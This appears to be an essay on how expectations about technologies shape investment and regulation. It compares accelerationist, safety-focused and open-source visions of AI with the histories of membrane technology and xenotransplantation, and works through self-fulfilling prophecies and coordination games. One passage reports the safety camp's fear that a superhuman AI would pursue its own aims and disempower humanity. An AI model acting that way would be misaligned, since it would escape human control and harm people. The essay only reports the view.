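# How rival visions of the AI future shape investment, regulation and research agendas

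## What expectations do, and who expects what of AI

Expectations about a technology are beliefs about its future that people act on before anyone can check them. For example, an investor may buy shares in a company that has no product yet, or a parliament may write rules for a machine nobody has built. Sociologists have studied such beliefs since the early 1990s. Expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) are unusually contested, because the people who build, fund and regulate it disagree about whether it will lead to abundance or catastrophe, and about who should control it.

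On Sunday 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and a co-author, Alap Shah, published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. It described an economy in which AI agents had replaced white-collar workers, unemployment stood at 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies had fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes this as "a scenario, not a prediction". On Monday the index fell 1%. Shares in American Express, KKR and Blackstone, which the essay named, also fell (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*). It is hard to say whether the essay caused these falls. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) attributed the day's losses to the tariffs and an ongoing sell-off of companies that AI might undercut,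 and did not mention the essay.

### Looking at the future

One can ask whether the forecast in an essay like that is right, as the trading firm Citadel Securities did within days when it responded with hiring figures. One can also ask what people do with the forecast, including who passes it on, who sells shares and who quotes it to a minister. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, called this second approach a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". They wanted to know how people use expectations about the future to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty in the present. A forecast can have large effects even if it turns out to be wrong.

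Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer seemed to offer a way to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. About a decade later, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, who by then found the earlier optimism naive. Researchers had expected few difficulties once they overcame the first, violent form of rejection, but then met other immune barriers. The early expectations had still influenced how the field was overseen. One regulator recalled that the official oversight body had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had assumed that the technology would involve whole organs, not cells for the brain.

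The interviewees agreed about the past but disagreed about its lessons for stem cells, which were by then the new promise. A biotechnology researcher with a lead role at the Roslin Institute, the Edinburgh centre known for cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles, and blamed the pressure to hype when raising money. A kidney surgeon who had worked on xenotransplantation thought stem cells would progress faster, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and growing human cells was not. Brown and Michael explained the difference with sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who produce a piece of knowledge doubt it because they see every day how contingent it is, and outsiders who oppose it doubt it too. The people in between, who use the knowledge without producing it, are the most confident.

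They added the proviso that scientists who are raising money speak as entrepreneurs, who sound certain. The incentives are also uneven, because founders can profit from an early rise in the share price, while investors, patients and policymakers bear most of the losses if the promise fails years later.

This may not carry over well to AI. Some of the boldest forecasts about AI come from people very close to the research, the reverse of what the trough predicts. The proviso can explain these forecasts, since the head of an AI company also has to raise money, but it explains them so easily that it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. Brown and Michael described their own fieldwork as a small snapshot. The safer lesson is to ask of any confident forecast which role its author is speaking in.

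### Expectation, vision, imaginary

Writers on this subject use several words for beliefs about the future, often loosely. Three of them need to stay apart.

An *expectation* is a statement or shared belief about a technology's future that people act on in the present. For example, "AI will help to defeat most diseases" becomes an expectation when somebody funds a laboratory because of it.

A *vision* is a connected set of expectations that also says which future is desirable and who should do what. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published one in October 2024 under the title *Machines of Loving Grace*. It combines the defeat of disease with a doubling of the human lifespan and a lasting victory of liberal democracy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had published a much shorter essay, *The Intelligence Age*, a few weeks earlier. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026)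 compares the two and finds that both place the companies building the technology at the centre of the good future. Sociologists call this sort of text a "vanguard vision", meaning a picture of the future drawn by those nearest to the technology, who claim the authority to say what it means.

A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a vision that institutions have adopted and publicly act out, so that it passes for common sense. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 to describe how nations tie their scientific projects to an idea of what the nation is. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" attainable through advances in science and technology. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne point out that the new definition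 extended the term beyond states to companies, social movements and professional societies.

The clearest example for AI is still a national one. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The four governments differed over much, but all treated AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state had to lead. Their shared premise has become an imaginary, because four such different governments start from it and none feels obliged to argue for it.

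The line between a vision and an imaginary is disputable. Barkett counts the two chief executives' essays as imaginaries already because a large company backs each one. But an imaginary must by definition be "collectively held", and Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of the two texts cannot establish whether they persuaded any audience. A stricter usage seems better, in which a company's vision becomes an imaginary only when other institutions build it into their budgets, laws or teaching.

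### How the study of expectations began

The field's founding text is Van Lente's Dutch doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). It traces expectations at three levels: a research project at the chemicals company Akzo, where they shaped the agenda and protected the project from being cut; the rise of membrane technology as a field; and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Once others count on a technique to do what was promised, the people who made the promise have to deliver.

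Interest spread over the following decade, as governments began to treat research as a matter of strategy. The Expectations Network, founded in 2002, brought together scholars from economics, sociology and the study of innovation. Workshops followed in Utrecht in 2003 and at Risø in Denmark in 2004. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004), the background paper for the Risø workshop, summarized what the group thought it had learned so far. Expectations in some fields rise and then collapse, sometimes more than once. A vision usually contains a script, a set of roles for developers, users and others, which is one way it guides people who have never met.

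*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) is the survey that later writers most often start from. Barkett sums up its main idea as a loop in which promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, and these make the promise likelier to come true. The idea is plausible, but failures in the field's own case studies are a reason for caution. Xenotransplantation, for example, had all three, yet pig kidneys did not become available for transplant on schedule.

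### Three visions of AI

In the *accelerationist vision*, faster AI development brings great benefits and slowing it is the main danger. Its best-known text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects intelligence and energy to feed each other's growth until material scarcity ends. "Everything good is downstream of growth," he writes. Accelerationists see stagnation and overregulation as the enemy and want governments to keep out of the way. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the online movement effective accelerationism, holds a version of this view.

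In the *safety-focused vision*, advanced AI could cause catastrophe, so people must make its development safe, slow it or stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, is at the strict end of this camp. Its researchers expect an AI that surpasses people to pursue its own aims and to disempower or kill humanity, perhaps only as a side effect. They want an international agreement to halt such work or regulate it strictly, with an "off switch" ready. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are also in this camp. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. Others in the camp would accept testing and slower development.

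Holders of the *open-source vision* want powerful AI to be freely available to download, study and modify, because they believe this promotes innovation, improves security and spreads power more widely. They fear a future in which a few companies or governments control the technology and everyone else rents it. They ask developers to publish their models and lawmakers not to penalise publication. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download, has built its business on this view, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for it for years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for it in a 2024 essay, but wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

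Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of three camps, the third being critical AI scholars such as those at the Distributed AI Research Institute. This group rejects the grand forecasts of both accelerationists and safety advocates, and gives priority to today's surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that each camp presents the path of the technology as fixed in advance. That is true of some writing in every camp, but it describes MIRI's demand for a halt rather badly, since people who campaign for an off switch must believe it could be used.

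People do not divide neatly among the three visions, so a person's camp is a poor guide to what they will support in a particular dispute. Anthropic warns of catastrophe, yet it builds some of the most capable models as fast as its competitors do. Andreessen has argued that open-source AI should spread without restriction, which shows that one person can hold two of the visions at once. Many safety researchers depend on openly released models because they cannot run certain experiments without access to a model's internals.

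Much of the dispute depends on three technical terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Last year's frontier model is usually this year's cheap one. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, so they have tended to base it on the amount of computation used in training.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it without asking its maker. People often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system. Many models that their makers advertise as open source do not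 meet that standard.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms people in most economically valuable work, while other writers require human-level performance on a range of mental tasks, whatever the economic result. Forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give dates for AGI ten years apart even if they agree about everything that will happen in between.

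### Making, coordinating or decorating

Suppose a company announces that AGI is near, and investors then pay for a very large data centre. The announcement may have helped create the future it described, if the money leads to the predicted AI and neither would have existed without the announcement. Or investors may have been going to put their money into AI anyway, and the announcement coordinated only where and when they did so by giving them all the same signal. Or the company may have ordered the chips a year earlier for ordinary commercial reasons, and the talk of AGI made no difference.

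Barkett considers a sceptic who takes the last view of the Altman and Amodei essays and says that talk of inevitability keeps valuations up while humanitarian language keeps regulators calm. Barkett calls this reading incomplete, arguing that the essays also help to create the role of steward of humanity's technological future, which the chief executives then appear merely to fill. That may be so, but it is a claim about the essays' effects on other people, and their wording cannot settle it. The wording of the accelerationist, safety-focused and open-source visions also cannot show whether they bring about the futures they describe, coordinate people or only justify decisions made for other reasons. That depends on what investors, lawmakers and researchers would have done without them.

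## How promises organised earlier technologies

Older technologies make it easier to see what a promise does, because their early promises have had decades to succeed or fail. One of the best-studied examples is the membrane, a thin layer that lets some substances through and holds others back. Hospitals use membranes to clean the blood of kidney patients, water companies to take salt out of seawater, and dairies to concentrate whey. Chemical plants can use them to separate mixtures without boiling them, which saves energy.

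### A field with no breakthrough behind it

In *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), Harro van Lente and Arie Rip asked how activities as different as improving dialysis filters and desalinating seawater came to count as one technology. They found that the activities had acquired a common name, but found no breakthrough that could explain the grouping. "Membrane technology" is an umbrella term that gathers separate lines of work into one field with one promise, that membranes would be useful wherever industry has to separate one substance from another. People working on either dialysis or desalination could now present their work as part of that larger future.

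The claim that there was "no breakthrough" is debatable. Around 1960, Sidney Loeb and Srinivasa Sourirajan, in Los Angeles, made a membrane that let water through fast enough to make desalination practical, and engineers still consider it a milestone. But the membrane alone hardly explains why people working on blood, milk and gas came to think they were in the same field.

Once membrane technology had a name, its members could write its history. These histories often begin in 1748, when the French cleric Jean-Antoine Nollet watched water pass through a pig's bladder into a vessel of alcohol, and go on to the chemists who studied diffusion in the nineteenth century. None of these people thought they were doing membrane technology. Van Lente and Rip treat this as history written backwards, in which authors start from the present label and collect whatever seems to lead up to it. This makes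 the field look old and steadily growing, so its promised future seems to be a continuation of that growth.

Smolders, a chemist at the University of Twente, acted as a spokesman for membrane technology in the Netherlands when the Dutch field was still small. He promised officials and firms that membranes had an industrial future, and the state responded with a research programme worth 25.8 million guilders over eight years. By 1990 about 70 researchers were working on some 45 projects, and the number of index entries on the subject had risen from 100 to 430.

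These figures show that the field grew, but they probably exaggerate how much. A chemist who had studied thin polymer films for years could become a membrane technologist by changing the title of a grant application. Counts of researchers, projects and index entries include relabelled work along with any new work, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. Relabelling still has consequences, because people who share a label go to the same conferences, referee one another's proposals and compete for the same money. After some years, they may well have become the field that the label described.

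Nanotechnology grew in a similar way. Borup and Konrad describe it as a heading that gathered, and partly aligned, existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some of the scientists working under the heading criticised it, finding it limiting as well as helpful. "AGI" and "AI safety" are also umbrella terms, and people working under them have similar complaints.

### From promise to requirement

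When Smolders first said that membranes had a future, the statement committed nobody to anything. Once officials accepted it, they put membranes on the agenda as a technology the country ought to develop. Researchers then had to show progress towards what had been promised, and officials, who had to defend the spending, needed the researchers to succeed. A company that could use membranes but stayed out of the field now had to explain why, whereas before it had simply not considered the matter.

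Borup and Konrad describe the step from promise to requirement, which van Lente identified in his thesis, as a cycle. It starts with a vague picture of the future, which funders and researchers turn into more specific functions that the technology must perform. These functions define a "protected space", a project with money and some shelter from the demand for immediate results. The project's results lead to new promises and new requirements. The gap between promise and technology may narrow with each round, but not always. Borup and Konrad contrast this with buying a consumer product, where the buyer gets the product soon after hearing what it can do and can check whether it does it.

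Once a promise becomes a requirement, even people who never believed it have to act on it. An official who inherits a membrane programme and privately thinks it is a waste still has to run it, set milestones and ask researchers why they missed them. A promise can therefore outlast the enthusiasm that produced it. Moore's law, which forecast that the number of components on a chip would double at regular intervals, is the best-known promise to become a timetable for an entire industry.

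Companies also acted because other companies were acting. X-Flow, a small membrane maker, the steel company Hoogovens and the oil company Shell all took positions in the field. Van Lente and Rip call this mutual positioning, in which actors take roles in a promised future by reacting to one another's roles. A steel company has no good way to check whether membranes will matter in fifteen years, but it can see who has joined the programme, who makes membranes and who might buy them, and then look for a role that no one has taken.

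In this situation, almost anything that others did was informative. Companies learned from a subsidy that officials and their advisers had looked at membranes and thought them worth supporting, and that competitors would soon have better access to the research. If a large company said nothing about membranes, it might have no interest in them or it might be hiding its progress. Secrecy was the more natural guess for someone who already believed that the field was promising, although the same silence about a technology without a promise would have meant nothing.

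Such evidence is weak because people can count it several times. If one company joins because a second has joined, and a third joins because there are now two, the third has learned much less about membranes than it supposes. The companies in the Dutch case may also have joined because membranes worked and the state was paying. A subsidy lowers the cost of research as well as changing beliefs, so we cannot tell how much the companies cared about the promise from the fact that they joined after the programme began.

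### Pig organs in 1996 and in 2025

The same obligations can make a failing promise worse. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) draws on van Lente to explain why expectations often collapse suddenly. As problems become apparent, a technology's advocates have to promise more to reassure their investors and allies. Eventually they cannot keep this up, support disappears all at once, and people look for someone to blame.

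Brown thinks this happened to xenotransplantation in Britain. The leading company, Imutran, belonged to the pharmaceutical group Novartis and was the field's best hope of reaching patients. One company in the field had expected clinical trials in 1996. But the organs did poorly in animal studies, and it became harder to cover this up with images of a limitless supply. Novartis then withdrew Imutran's funding almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

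Until then the promise had affected what regulators allowed. Regulators weigh the harm of an experiment against its expected benefit, so a larger promised benefit can justify a more harmful experiment. In the mid to late 1990s the British experiments on primates were among the most severe that the law permitted. A member of UKXIRA, the official body that oversaw the field, told Brown and Michael that people underplayed the harm to macaques and "grossly overestimated" the benefits. The member said this after the disappointment was common knowledge, and other members might have defended the original decisions. But the account shows a specific way that an expectation can change an official decision, whether or not the expectation is correct. The lack of neurologists on UKXIRA was another effect of the promise.

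MacKenzie developed the idea of the certainty trough in a study of nuclear missile guidance systems. In the trough are the users of knowledge, who are the most confident in it. The British regulators fit this pattern fairly well. They worked at some distance from the laboratories, and one remembered that xenotransplantation had seemed "just around the corner".

Brown and Michael found that the trough changes over time. Fewer people remained confident as the problems became known. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for pig organs early on, then lowered their expectations as they learned about the hurdles. Some of the confidence moved to stem cells. The chair of a national kidney patients' organisation reported that patients now thought stem cells had overtaken xenotransplantation, because growing human cells sounded simpler than growing an organ in an animal. The kidney surgeon who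 thought stem cells would move quickly had also seen the earlier promise fail.

Other patients had stopped trusting announcements in general. Brown quotes a discussion group of people with Parkinson's disease, in which one man said acquaintances kept asking him whether he had heard of the latest breakthrough. He would read about it, and then it would disappear. Another thought researchers should tell the public about a treatment only when it was 12 to 18 months from use. As prospective users, these people should have been confident, according to the simple version of the trough. Repeated disappointment seems to have affected their confidence more than their distance from the laboratory did.

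Pig organs eventually reached patients. In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, who was dying of heart disease, a heart from a pig with ten genetic changes. He lived for two months. In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a pig kidney into Richard Slayman, who also died about two months later. Tim Andrews, who received a pig kidney at the same hospital in January 2025, kept it for 271 days before doctors removed it. In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed United Therapeutics to begin a clinical trial of pig kidneys, and surgeons in New York carried out its first transplant later that year. This was 29 years after the trial that the British company had expected in 1996.

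The Roslin Institute researcher whom Brown and Michael interviewed had foreseen something like this. The researcher thought that the first phase of xenotransplantation was ending and that a second, if it came at all, would need "a new set of people with some robust technologies". The Maryland heart came from a pig supplied by Revivicor, a company that grew out of PPL Therapeutics, which had commercialised Roslin's cloning work. Cloning, and later gene editing, let breeders remove the pig genes that provoke the human immune system, whereas the pigs of the early 1990s had mostly carried an added human gene. The surgeon's ranking was wrong for kidneys, at least, because pig kidneys reached a formal trial before kidneys grown from stem cells.

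Later work on xenotransplantation depended heavily on techniques that other people had developed for other purposes, so the promise of the early 1990s did not simply come true late. That promise may have helped by attracting money for pig colonies and people who trained and stayed in the field. It may also have done harm, because investors who had lost money on pig organs were slower to try again. The history is consistent with either effect.

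The doubters also made mistakes. The same Roslin researcher said that gene therapy, which treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, had "died pretty much a death". That seemed reasonable at the time, because two children in a French trial had developed leukaemia and regulators had suspended trials. Brown criticised the British government for promising £10 million for gene therapy only months after the suspension, and for suggesting that licences might follow in five to ten years. The European Union approved its first gene therapy nine years later, in 2012. It sold very badly, but several more successful ones followed. So the people closest to the research may be more doubtful than others without being better forecasters.

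### The hype cycle

Xenotransplantation and gene therapy both seem to fit the most popular account of technological promises, the "hype cycle". Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced this five-stage curve in 1995. A breakthrough attracts attention (the "technology trigger"), and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint, then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people find out what the technology is good for, and reach a "plateau of productivity". Gartner publishes new curves every year, marking each technology's supposed position, and companies use them to decide when to invest.

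Most technologies do not follow the Gartner hype cycle. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed every Gartner hype cycle for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He concluded, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, that the median technology does not follow the curve and that people think otherwise because they misremember how technologies arrived. Gartner had also failed to identify most of the period's important technologies early on. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Investors who buy at the bottom because they expect the curve to turn upwards will therefore usually lose their bet.

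Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the hype curve in Gartner's own databases, the most likely place to find it, and reported inconsistencies. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) reached a similar result by comparing cases in more depth. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, they examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of certain materials to carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that are cold but fairly easy to reach. The three cases differ in the type of technology and the setting where people would use it, and their patterns of hype varied a lot. Van Lente and colleagues concluded that the study of expectations still lacked a theory to explain these differences.

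Brown and Michael had already found that the usual story of early optimism and later obstruction is circular. High expectations are taken as evidence that a technology is young, and its youth is then used to explain the high expectations. The hype cycle has the same problem if an analyst places a technology on the curve by how excited people are, and then uses that position to predict how excited they will become. Avoiding this requires a separate measure of the technology's progress, such as its cost or failure rate.

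Even a technology that follows the curve may do so for reasons other than those Gartner gives. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can produce the pattern of rise, fall and recovery. If so, a recovery in expectations would not show that the technology had improved.

Despite these objections, the curve is partly right. Early expectations about a much-discussed technology are often too high, and disappointment is common. But there is little evidence that recovery generally follows.

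### Why broad promises last longer

Not every field keeps its support after a disappointment. Van Lente and colleagues concluded that a field's ability to cope depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Ruef and Markard (2010), who studied fuel cells for heating and powering buildings, had distinguished three levels. Expectations at the lowest level concern a particular project or product and can change quickly. Expectations about a whole field are more durable, and beliefs about what society needs, such as cleaner energy, usually last longest.

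A promise about a product can be tested. If a company says that it will transplant pig organs into patients in 1996, everyone can see in 1997 whether it has done so. The claim that "membranes will change how industry separates substances" has no date, specific user or specific device attached to it. When gas separation disappoints, supporters can point to water treatment and keep the general claim. Borup and Konrad found a similar pattern in information technology, where a few very general visions covered most of the field and many local expectations followed them. When a local project fails in such a field, the general vision stays in place, and the people involved can move to another project under the same heading.

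Research can also outlast the promise that attracted its funding. By the time of Brown and Michael's interviews, transplanting pig organs into patients looked a distant prospect. But immunologists and geneticists had taken up some of the techniques for their own research, which did not depend on a revolution in transplant surgery. Brown and Michael saw gene therapy going the same way. Judged by their headline promises, both fields would have seemed dead, but work in them later made a return possible.

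When a promise is so broad that no particular failure can refute it, it is hard to hold anyone to it. Rip observed in 2006 that advocates of nanotechnology tended to describe it as revolutionary and as covering an enormous range of research when they spoke of benefits, but to say the technologies were not so new when they spoke of risks. The survival of a broad promise is therefore rather weak evidence that the technology is any good.

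The explanation may also run partly the other way. Technologies with many uses are better investments than those with one, because every use is less likely to fail at once. Their supporters can honestly make broad promises, and the technologies will survive disappointment for reasons that have little to do with rhetoric. To separate the two explanations, one would want cases where supporters made broad promises about a technology that turned out to be narrow. High-temperature superconductivity may be the closest case here. After its discovery in 1986, people talked of loss-free power grids and floating trains, but its commercial uses long remained specialised.

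### Waiting games

High expectations for a technology can also fail to prompt action. *Dual Dynamics of Promises, and Waiting Games around Emerging Nanotechnologies* (Parandian, Rip and te Kulve, 2012) describes how this happened with nanotechnology. Governments and companies agreed that the field had a great future, and public money for research was plentiful. But the promises were open-ended, and firms were reluctant to invest in particular products. Suppliers waited for customers to say what they wanted, while customers waited for suppliers to show them something that worked.

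Promising a more valuable market may not persuade firms to invest early. Suppose a new component will be worth V to a firm if a market for it forms, the chance of this is p, and developing the component costs c. A firm that invests now can expect to gain pV − c. A firm that waits to see whether the market forms pays c only if it does, but loses some amount d by arriving late, so it can expect to gain p(V − d − c). Waiting is better whenever (1 − p)c is larger than pd, and this condition does not depend on V.

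For example, suppose the component costs 10 million euros to develop, arriving late would lose the firm 5 million, and the chance of a market is one half. If the market is worth 30 million to the firm, the expected profit is 5 million from investing now and 7.5 million from waiting. If the market is worth 300 million, the figures are 140 million and 142.5 million. The firm should wait in both cases, because waiting is worth 2.5 million more. With the higher promise, the firm keeps sending people to conferences and funding a little research, but it still has no reason to invest first.

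The result depends on keeping d fixed. In a market where the first firm takes most of the customers, a bigger market means a bigger loss from arriving late, so a higher promise does make firms hurry. The chance p is not fixed either. A market forms only if somebody makes the product, so when everyone waits, the chance falls and waiting looks even more sensible. Firms can then keep waiting even though they all believe the promise.

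The Dutch membrane programme may have worked partly because it gave firms a reason to act on the promise early. Public money reduced the cost of starting, and firms that saw others commit had more reason to expect suppliers and customers to appear. But nanotechnology had far larger public programmes, so money alone cannot explain the difference. Membrane researchers could also point to uses that already worked, such as dialysis and desalination, which helped a company work out roughly where it might fit. This was harder in nanotechnology, where the promised uses ranged from sunscreen to molecular machines.

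### Missing comparisons

Most of these studies began with a field that had already formed, or a hope that was already famous, and traced how people had talked about it. This method is useful for finding out how a promise might work, and it makes the step from promise to requirement quite believable, but it is a poor way to find out how often promises work. For each professor who succeeded as Smolders did, there may have been several who promised just as much for some other technology but whom the ministry turned down, leaving no field for a sociologist to study. Xenotransplantation helps a little because it failed, but it too had first attracted a great deal of money and attention.

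Interviews add a further difficulty, because people remember the beginning differently once they know how things turned out. Brown and Michael's interviewees were looking back on pig organs at the field's low point. They would probably have described the same early optimism in other terms if they had been interviewed in 1995 or 2025.

A technology can evidently spread widely without much hype, at least when it is cheap to try and its buyers can quickly tell whether it works. In the 1980s politicians and newspapers talked a great deal about industrial robots but much less about programmable logic controllers, the small, rugged computers that run machines on a production line. Fleck, Webster and Williams pointed out in 1990 that these controllers had arguably done more to automate factories. Mullany's finding that Gartner missed most of the important technologies supports the same conclusion.

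Promises may still be useful where a technology is expensive and its results are years away, which is where people make most of them. To find out, one would have to compare fields that looked equally good at the start, only some of which got a programme. For membranes, the obvious candidates are the other fields whose spokesmen asked the Dutch state for money in the same years and did not get it.

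## When a prediction makes itself true, and when it only coordinates

It is hard to tell whether the promise of membrane technology created a Dutch industry, coordinated firms that already wanted to invest, or made no difference. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires definitions strict enough that a case could fail to meet them.

### The rumour and the bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, gives the oldest definition and illustrates it with an imagined bank that is sound in 1932. Factory workers hear that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so as the queues grow the rumour becomes true.

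Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the false belief come true. Depositors who predict that their bank will collapse can cause it to collapse, whereas astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the depositors can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along.

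A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believed it and acted on it, and that would otherwise have failed. The last condition is hard to establish. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The prophecy fulfilled itself if the teacher's belief led to harder work and more encouragement, and the pupil would have done badly under a teacher who believed the opposite. If the pupil would have done well anyway, the teacher was simply right, but someone in the classroom could not tell the two cases apart.

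Biggs adds that some of the people involved must mistakenly think that their belief merely followed the facts. This rules out conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know they keep left because they expect others to. The condition is awkward for technology, because an investor may know that a company will survive only if others fund it too. It seems better to keep the causal condition and treat the misunderstanding as common but optional.

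Merton's example is rather weak. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank failures, including the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton based the story, and finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed already differed from the survivors before they failed. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances than the people in the queue, and they kept their money in sound banks. A run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a while, but whether it reopened usually depended on its finances.

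### Meeting at Grand Central

Merton's depositors would all have been better off staying at home, and each would have done so if sure that the others would. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this coordination problem separately. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described asking people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

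Grand Central has no merit as a meeting place except that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. In another of his puzzles, one player had lost $16 and another had found it, and they could keep the money only if they wrote down compatible claims without talking. A mediator with no power over either player suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All fifteen people Schelling asked accepted this split.

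A *coordination device* is a public signal that leads people to choose compatible actions when several outcomes are possible. Schelling's simplest example is a department store sign telling customers who lose each other to meet at the information booth. The sign works even though it makes no prediction that could be right or wrong. Schelling wrote that people who need such a signal cannot be choosy about its source.

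*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that shared timelines for AGI can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure investment and the preparation of regulation. The shared date could be wrong by several years and still serve this purpose, because people would still be planning around the same date.

### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms can each invest 4 million euros in a new technology. Each investor receives 10 million if at least six firms invest, because suppliers, trained staff and customers then appear. If fewer than six invest, they receive nothing. A firm that stays out neither gains nor loses.

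Let q be a firm's estimate of the chance that at least five of the other nine will invest. Investing earns the firm 10q − 4 on average, so it invests if q is above 0.4.

Two outcomes are stable. If all ten firms invest, each gains 6 million and would give that up by pulling out. If none invests, a firm that went ahead alone would lose 4 million. Any number in between is unstable, because with one to five investors, each loses money and would rather be out, and with six to nine, the firms outside would gain by joining. Economists call outcomes in which people's expectations of one another prove correct "fulfilled-expectations equilibria". *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) describes how they became the standard tool for studying technologies that are worth more to each user as more people adopt them.

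Now suppose that every firm puts q at 0.3. Each expects to lose 1 million on average by investing, so all ten stay out, and their pessimism proves correct. Then a respected institute publishes a forecast that the technology will take off. If this lifts q to 0.5 at every firm, each expects to gain 1 million on average, all ten invest, and each in fact gains 6 million. Neither the technology nor its cost has changed. The forecast is a self-fulfilling prophecy because nobody would have invested without it.

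If a firm assumes that the other nine decide independently, q is 0.3 when it gives each of them about a 42% chance of investing, and 0.5 when it gives each a 50% chance. A forecast can therefore raise q from 0.3 to 0.5 by shifting the firm's estimate for each competitor by only about eight percentage points. A forecast that raised q from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple firms' confidence but change none of their decisions.

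The forecast also has to reach enough firms. If only five read and believe it, those five invest and lose 4 million each, whereas a sixth would have made the investment profitable for all of them. So the forecast has to be public, and each firm has to think that the others have seen it. *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) analyses a similar investment choice for players matched in pairs, where both investing and neither investing are again stable. The less likely a player thinks her partner is to invest, the higher the return she needs before she will invest herself. Decisions in one pair can affect decisions in another, even if no player thinks about how the others form their expectations.

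The institute's forecast both coordinated the firms and came true, so it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose the institute had instead predicted that the technology would replace every older method within ten years. The firms might have responded in the same way and gained the same 6 million each, while most factories went on using the older methods. The forecast would then have been wrong, but it would still have coordinated the investment, as a well-attended trade fair might have done.

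The threshold is 0.4 because a firm risks 4 to receive 10. Biggs points out that a depositor who hears a rumour faces much more lopsided stakes, because withdrawing savings costs little compared with the total loss that can follow if the bank fails. If withdrawing costs 1 and a failure costs 100, even a 2% chance of failure justifies withdrawing, so a bank run can start with much less conviction than a new industry requires.

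### The same forecast with other payoffs

Suppose that the technology does not work, so investors receive nothing even if all ten invest, whatever they believe. If the forecast misleads all ten into investing, they lose 40 million between them. They have coordinated as well as before, and no firm can tell from the number of other investors that the money was wasted this time.

Investors can even make money for a while from something that does not work. In Boston in 1920, Charles Ponzi promised a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly from trading in international postal coupons, which he never attempted. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and they told their friends. Biggs reports that the scheme grew from seventeen investors in January to about twenty thousand in July. Each payment made the business seem sound, when it was only evidence that more people had joined. Rising share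 prices can mislead people about a technology in a similar way, without any fraud.

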